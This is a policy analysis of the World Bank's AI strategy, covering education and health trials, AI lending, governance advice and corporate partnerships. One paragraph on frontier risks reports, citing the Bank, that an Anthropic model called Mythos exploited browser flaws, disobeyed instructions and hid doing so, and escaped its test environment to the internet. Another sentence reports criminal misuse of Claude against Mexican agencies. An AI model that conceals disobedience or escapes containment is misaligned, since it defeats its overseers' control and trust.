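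The amount students learn in "a year of schooling" also varies. *Equivalent Years of Schooling* (Evans and Yuan, 2019) estimated that students in a sample of low- and middle-income countries gain only 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations in literacy in a normal year. By that standard, Rori's result would be worth roughly two years, partly because students learn so little in a normal year.

The Bank's own trial in Nigeria used a different kind of tool, Microsoft Copilot running on GPT-4, then one of the most capable general models in the world. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which randomly selected first-year senior secondary students used Copilot in a six-week after-school English program guided by teachers. Scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on a test that covered English, digital skills and knowledge of AI, and by 0.23 in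 English alone.

The Nigerian study equated its gains with 1.5 to 2 years of ordinary schooling. Applying Evans and Yuan's range to the combined score of 0.31 gives almost exactly that figure. The English result alone would be worth about 1.1 to 1.5 years, which is a fairer figure for an English program and still impressive after six weeks. As in Ghana, the students received extra teaching time. The Nigerian trial had the stronger design because participants were chosen at random, but it was much shorter than the Ghana study.

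In health, one of the largest tests also involved a general model. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya. Some clinicians had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that checked their decisions and warned of possible mistakes. In a sample of records reviewed by independent doctors, these clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without the assistant. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they reported feeling afterward, so the evidence is stronger for better decisions than for better health. OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, helped run the study.

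There is no comparable evidence for Plantix. Choi notes that its developers have struggled to measure its effect beyond indirect indicators such as the number of users. A farmer may get a correct diagnosis from the app and still lose the crop because the treatment costs too much or arrives late. The World Bank's *Making AI Work for All* (2026) describes the Bank's new AI Repository as a collection of more than 100 uses from over 65 countries. The repository is a good place to find ideas, but the number of uses doesn't show whether they work.

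The trials in Nigeria and Kenya support giving AI a narrow task and having a trained person supervise it. They provide no evidence that the model itself should be small.

### Loans, data centers and cloud computing

The Bank does not appear to publish a total for its AI lending. In public loans, AI is usually one part of a larger farm, health or education project, like the digital components described earlier, for which the Bank also gives no amount. A loan of several hundred million dollars might include a chatbot that costs very little. Counting the whole loan as AI finance would greatly overstate the total, while counting only projects with "AI" in their title would miss most of the AI work.

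Investments in data centers are easier to identify. In April 2025, IFC announced $100 million in debt financing for Raxio, a company that builds and runs data centers in several African countries. This is only partly AI finance, because such data centers also house equipment for banks, telecom operators and government agencies. The Bank has published no matching totals for IBRD loans or MIGA guarantees that support data centers or cloud services, so readers cannot compare its spending on small AI with its spending on the infrastructure for big AI.

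Banga's speeches focus mainly on small AI, but the 2025 strategy also covers infrastructure for big AI. One large data center could cost more than dozens of small AI pilots, so if the Bank published its spending on each, the figures might show a strategy quite different from the one in the speeches.

### Objections and replies

Pilots are much easier to start than to expand. The Bank partly concedes this in a blog post, which says that small AI "may have limits in scale". Each narrow tool needs its own data, testing, maintenance and budget, so a ministry that wants twenty tools must manage twenty of each. The Bank's answer is to make governments better customers. *World Development Report 2026* urges them to test and evaluate AI tools and buy more of those that succeed. Choi proposes grants for small AI models in priority sectors, with a purchase commitment linked to results. This is a good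 proposal because it gives developers a customer after the pilot money runs out, but governments must be able to tell which tools worked.

The claim that small AI is cheap has also drawn criticism. *What the Global South Teaches Silicon Valley About Deploying AI Responsibly* (2026), an essay that draws on work in West Africa, argues that "smaller deployment does not mean cheaper development", because research, data collection and fitting a model to a device are expensive even when the final product is modest. The essay also argues that small AI is not only for developing countries, since rural clinics in North America and disaster teams need the same tools. A wider market would help to spread the development costs, so the Bank may be making small AI harder to finance by presenting it as a solution for poor countries.

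General models keep getting cheaper. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) between November 2022 and October 2024. At such prices, a ministry may do better to give a general model narrow instructions than to pay for a specialized one. The case for models that run on the phone is strongest where connections are poor or data are sensitive. Elsewhere it weakens as prices fall, and the Bank would be wise to let each project team choose the model that performs best for the money.

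Cheap access carries the risk that poorer countries will remain buyers of other people's technology. The Bank takes this risk seriously. *World Development Report 2026* points out that a small number of companies control the most advanced models, the chips and the data centers. Choi's slides describe how RobotsMali, a project that uses AI to write schoolbooks in Bambara, came to depend on outside platforms because Mali had too little computing power of its own. Banga's favorite farming example also runs on an outside platform, built by Google.

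The Bank replies that concentration also saves money, because countries can customize models that others spent billions to create. It advises them to design national systems that work with several providers. Choi suggests open licenses, a national collection of open-source models and computing centers that neighboring countries share. With these measures, a government could change suppliers if prices rose or a company withdrew a service. It would still be a customer, but with more bargaining power, which is probably the best position available to most low-income countries in the near future.

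## AI governance advice, training and outside partners

Governments that buy AI from foreign companies still need rules for what those companies may do in their countries. The Bank advises on these rules and trains the officials who write them. It also works with Google, Mastercard and the US Treasury, each of which has technology to sell or promote. The terms of these partnerships matter because the Bank warns countries against depending on one supplier.

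### Voluntary standards, then the law

In *World Development Report 2026*, the World Bank advises governments to start with voluntary industry standards, such as published methods for testing or auditing an AI system. If companies still cause harm, governments should enforce existing laws on privacy, consumer protection and cybercrime, and write new ones only for harms those laws don't cover. The report also advises governments to coordinate with each other so that a small company can sell across borders without facing different rules in every country.

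This order suits countries with few specialists. Experts have published or begun more than 800 AI standards, and they can revise a standard much faster than a parliament can amend a law. Many regulators could not enforce a complicated new law. In low-income countries, 43 percent of data protection authorities strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15 percent in high-income countries.

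Existing laws have sometimes worked well. In 2023, Senegal's privacy regulator stopped a company from using facial recognition to monitor its staff, and Kenya's regulator suspended Worldcoin, which was scanning people's irises for a digital ID. In January 2026, the Philippines used a cybercrime law to block Grok, an AI assistant that people were using to make sexual images of others without their consent. The government lifted the ban five days later, after Grok's developer added safeguards.

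Enforcement is harder when a company has little to lose by leaving. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025, the company said it might withdraw from the country. Rich countries have trouble too. Italy fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million in 2022 and has still not managed to enforce the penalty. The Bank therefore recommends joint investigations and regional agreements. It also warns against trade deals that stop governments from demanding a company's source code, because a regulator may need it for an audit.

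The report does not recommend copying the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter duties for riskier systems. The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so there is little evidence of how well they work. Six economies outside the EU have passed AI laws that cover every sector. These range from Japan's, which has no penalties, to Kazakhstan's, which largely follows the EU's risk categories.

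The foreword recommends encouraging industry to develop voluntary standards, but the chapter on regulation goes further. It calls for safeguards before AI spreads widely, because harm can grow quickly and lost trust is hard to regain. It also warns that companies may adopt standards on paper and ignore them in practice, and it tells governments to write the most important ones into law when rights or safety are at stake.

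The weak point in the advice is that developing countries have limited influence over the standards. Writing a standard means deciding what counts as "fair" or "safe", and only a third of the members of the main international committee on AI standards come from developing countries. A government that starts with voluntary standards is therefore adopting rules written largely elsewhere, often by the companies they apply to. The Bank acknowledges this and urges poorer countries to take part, but committee work takes years of staff time, which the poorest governments are least able to spare.

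### Sorting countries by readiness

The Bank's earlier report, *Global Trends in AI Governance*, made a similar case for combining innovation with protection. According to the Bank's *Data and AI* web page, the report calls for encouraging innovation by reducing risks such as bias, privacy violations and a lack of transparency.

The World Bank's *Emerging Global Trends in AI Governance* (2025), a set of slides, compares the tools available to governments. It describes companies' own ethical codes as "inappropriate for high-risk use cases". This need not contradict the later advice, because the slides put technical standards in a separate category, with non-binding principles from international bodies. Binding law is enforceable but needs skilled regulators. Regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision, are useful for learning but expensive. The 2026 report estimates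 that sandboxes for financial technology have cost from about $25,000 to more than $1 million each.

The slides also sort countries by AI readiness, using a preparedness score from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and a ranking of 193 governments by Oxford Insights, a consultancy. Countries in the lowest group are supposed to concentrate on small AI, with more emphasis on big AI as readiness rises.

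| Group | IMF score | Oxford Insights rank | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Below 0.40 | Below 100th | Zambia, Bangladesh, Algeria |
| Emerging | 0.40 to 0.549 | 41st to 100th | Thailand, Brazil, Kenya |
| Advanced | 0.55 or higher | Top 40 | Malaysia, Poland, Chile |

A country counts as advanced if it meets either threshold. The ranking is a poor guide to progress because a country can improve and still fall if others improve faster. Readiness also differs from use. Kenya is only in the middle group, but about 40 percent of its formal firms with at least five employees were using AI by 2025, roughly the same share as in the United States. The groupings may help the Bank decide what to offer first, but they are too broad for decisions such as whether a health ministry should buy a small model or a large one.

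The Bank has a handbook on writing national AI strategies. Its staff compared 30 existing strategies and found that health care, agriculture and education were the most common priorities. More than 80 countries had published a strategy by mid-2026, but only one of the 25 low-income countries, Rwanda, had done so. Publishing a strategy is easier than carrying it out, so having one is weak evidence that a government can manage AI well.

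### The risks the Bank names

In its August report, the World Bank (2026) said its main worries were wider gaps between countries, inequality within them, concentrated market power, weaker trust in public institutions, and new risks to safety, rights and social cohesion.

The report gives examples of most of these. One government's AI system cut off a 67-year-old widow's subsidized grain because it confused her late husband, a street vendor, with a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. In the Netherlands, an AI system's false accusations of benefit fraud affected 26,000 parents and led the government to resign. Some Kenyans who labeled data for AI companies in 2023 earned as little as $1.32 an hour, barely above the minimum wage, for work that included reviewing graphic content. The report also projects that the gap in AI use between high-income countries and the rest will grow from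 24 to 46 percentage points by 2035 if adoption follows the path of earlier technologies.

The report also covers dangers from the most advanced AI systems. Its cybersecurity section describes Mythos, an Anthropic model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major web browser tested. According to the World Bank, Mythos sometimes disobeyed instructions during testing and hid that it had done so. It also escaped its test environment, reached the internet and published details of the escape online. The report says that safety and geopolitical risks could matter more for jobs and productivity than the technology itself.

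Its overview nevertheless sets aside forecasts of AI that matches human thinking and focuses on how countries can use AI now. The Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, goes further in the foreword, writing that developing countries should let the rich world "agonize over whether AI will one day doom humanity".

There is a practical case for Gill's advice, since Zambia cannot control how an American company trains its models and its officials have more urgent work. But the report's evidence on hacking makes the advice hard to follow, because poorer countries are among the least able to defend themselves against people who misuse the most advanced models. In December 2025, hackers used Anthropic's Claude to steal 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. Only six low-income countries have an emergency response team in the main international network for handling such attacks.

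### Training officials

The Bank designed its AI Academy for directors and deputy directors of government departments. According to the 2025 slides, they study AI trends, ways to assess their country's readiness, and different forms of regulation. They then practice with policy simulations and cases from their own sector, such as agriculture or education. The slides describe the plan but do not report results or the number of graduates.

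Directors are a sensible group to train because many of them decide what to buy. According to the 2026 report, officials need to understand how people will use a tool, judge a seller's claims and connect government data safely, but they don't need to know how to train a model. A good test of the academy would be whether its graduates reject bad contracts or negotiate better ones. Regulators need longer support, since even British regulators in health, finance and communications didn't know enough about AI, according to Alan Turing Institute research cited in the report.

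The Bank's Global AI and Digital Knowledge Center opened in South Korea in December 2025. South Korea has useful experience, including one of the first broad AI laws outside the EU. It also has products to sell, since Samsung and SK Hynix are among the world's leading AI hardware companies. Visiting officials would also benefit from hearing about other countries' choices, including Japan's AI law, which carries no penalties.

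### Google and the farms of Uttar Pradesh

Google and the Bank announced their alliance on 14 October 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Google and World Bank Partner on AI-Powered Services in Emerging Markets*. Google supplies cloud computing and its Gemini models, and the Bank its development experience. They plan to help governments build "Open Network Stacks" for agriculture, health care and job training. Google promises services that work on simple devices and in more than 40 languages. The alliance reportedly aims to reach up to 25 countries and 100 million people in five years.

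An open network stack lets a farmer reach many organizations through one app. For example, she might ask aloud, in her own language, where to buy rice seed. An AI assistant turns her question into a standard request, and the network sends it to every seed seller that has joined. The sellers' offers come back in the same format, so the assistant can compare them and read them out. If she chooses one, the assistant sends her order to the seller through the network. Google describes a similar service in India that covers weather, seeds, harvest times and market prices, and is available through any compatible app.

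The common format comes from Beckn, an open set of rules for such networks. Without common rules, the farmer might need a different app for each seller, or one company might own the marketplace and set its terms. Google's charitable arm, Google.org, is funding Networks for Humanity, a new nonprofit that will build on Beckn, set up regional laboratories and run pilots.

The alliance grew out of a pilot in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, for which Google did not charge. Google said the pilot had helped "thousands of smallholder farmers increase profitability", but its announcement did not include the size of the increase or a comparison with other farmers.

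The World Bank's *Farming is building a stronger rural economy in Uttar Pradesh, India* (2026) describes two farmers who used direct seeded rice, a method of planting seed straight into the field instead of transplanting seedlings from a nursery. One more than doubled her usual harvest, to 9 tonnes per hectare, and the other cut his costs by up to 10,000 rupees per hectare. The article describes the AI platform separately, so these gains are not evidence for it. Two farmers' accounts are weak evidence even for the planting method.

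Researchers can measure what AI advice is worth to farmers. In the southern Indian state of Telangana, they studied how farmers responded to AI weather forecasts. Some farmers increased their farm spending by up to a third, and others saved up to $560 each, according to the 2026 report. A similar study in Uttar Pradesh could compare villages that receive the service early with those that receive it later. Until someone does that, the case for taking the model to other countries rests mostly on Google's and the Bank's descriptions of it.

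The state got a pilot without paying for Google's work, and the Bank got a project it can show to other governments. Google gets experience with public services and, if governments keep the system, possible cloud customers. This is not improper, but a free pilot gives one supplier a head start before any competition begins.

### Mastercard and the US Treasury

The Bank co-chairs the MADE Alliance, which promotes digital access in Africa, with the African Development Bank and Mastercard. Mastercard knows how to run large payment systems, and it would benefit if more Africans used its products. Banga used to run Mastercard, which gives the Bank an extra reason to disclose who chooses the technology for the alliance's projects. The 2026 report's main examples of payment systems are India's UPI and Brazil's Pix, public networks that many banks and apps share. UPI processed more than 12 billion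 payments in December 2023. An African government working with the alliance should at least estimate the cost of a public network like these before it commits to a private one.

The US government's interest is more explicit. In February 2026, during an AI summit in New Delhi, the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* announced that the Treasury "is launching a new fund at the World Bank" to help countries overcome barriers to adopting AI. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Ties AI Exports, Standards, Financing to New Global Strategies* described the fund as part of a drive to sell American AI abroad, along with an initiative on standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

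The announcement does not make clear whether the fund had any money at that point, and it sets neither a size for the fund nor a limit on which suppliers countries can use. Whether suppliers are limited matters more. The Bank's founding treaty bars it from requiring borrowers to spend a loan in any particular member country, but that rule applies to loans, and a fund financed by a donor may have its own agreement. The fund could help countries compare suppliers if the agreement lets them buy from anyone, but if it favors American products, the Bank would be helping the United States, its largest shareholder, win customers.

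The summit also showed how far Washington's priorities are from the Bank's call for precaution. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House's science and technology office, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he recalled that Vice President JD Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the AI debate "from safety to opportunity".

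### Can open standards prevent dependence?

The 2026 report describes how the United States and China use finance and market access to spread their own technology. Its American example is the American AI Exports Program, which promotes "full-stack" packages of hardware, software and services. The report advises developing countries to buy from several countries instead, make sure the parts work together, and write contracts that let them move their data to another supplier. To follow this advice, a country that accepts a complete American package would have to insist on replaceable parts from the start.

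The World Bank does not want countries to build everything themselves either. A national data center still needs foreign chips, and many small national systems would lose the savings of a global market. Its compromise also has drawbacks, since parts from different countries may not work together and may come with conflicting rules. The compromise also relies on open models, which anyone can download and adapt, but their share of notable new releases has been falling since 2020.

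The Bank and Google can respond to fears of dependence by pointing to the open network. This is persuasive for the part of the system that connects farmers and sellers, because a new app or seed company can join without Google's permission, but it is less relevant to the AI model and the cloud. A state could have an open marketplace and still struggle to replace Gemini if its instructions, test results and records of farmers' questions are stored in a form that only Google's tools can use. Officials could check this before signing by running a few hundred real questions through a rival model and estimating the cost of switching.

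Some critics doubt that openness is enough, arguing that ordinary open licenses let rich companies take local data without fair payment. The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License was created to address this concern for African data. It gives users in Africa and other developing countries easier terms and requires users elsewhere to pay royalties or provide other benefits. This could bring communities some income, but it might also discourage companies from supporting smaller languages. For a farm network, the state should settle who owns the recordings of farmers' voices and whether a supplier may train models on them.

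Others worry about influence over the advice itself. Google's head of public policy, Karan Bhatia, sat on the 2026 report's ten-person advisory panel. He was the only member from a large technology company, and most of the others were ministers or officials. The report describes protests against Google's planned data center in Uruguay and a Chilean court ruling that revoked part of a permit for another, so Bhatia's presence is weak evidence of bias. Still, including one large supplier and none of its rivals was an odd choice for a report about depending on too few companies.

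In the Indian state of Maharashtra, the Bank is working with the state government and the EkStep Foundation, a nonprofit, on an open-source tool that gives farmers advice in several languages. The project may soon allow a useful comparison with Uttar Pradesh. If the Bank published the running costs and farmers' results for both states, other governments could see what they would gain or lose by choosing a tool that no single company controls.
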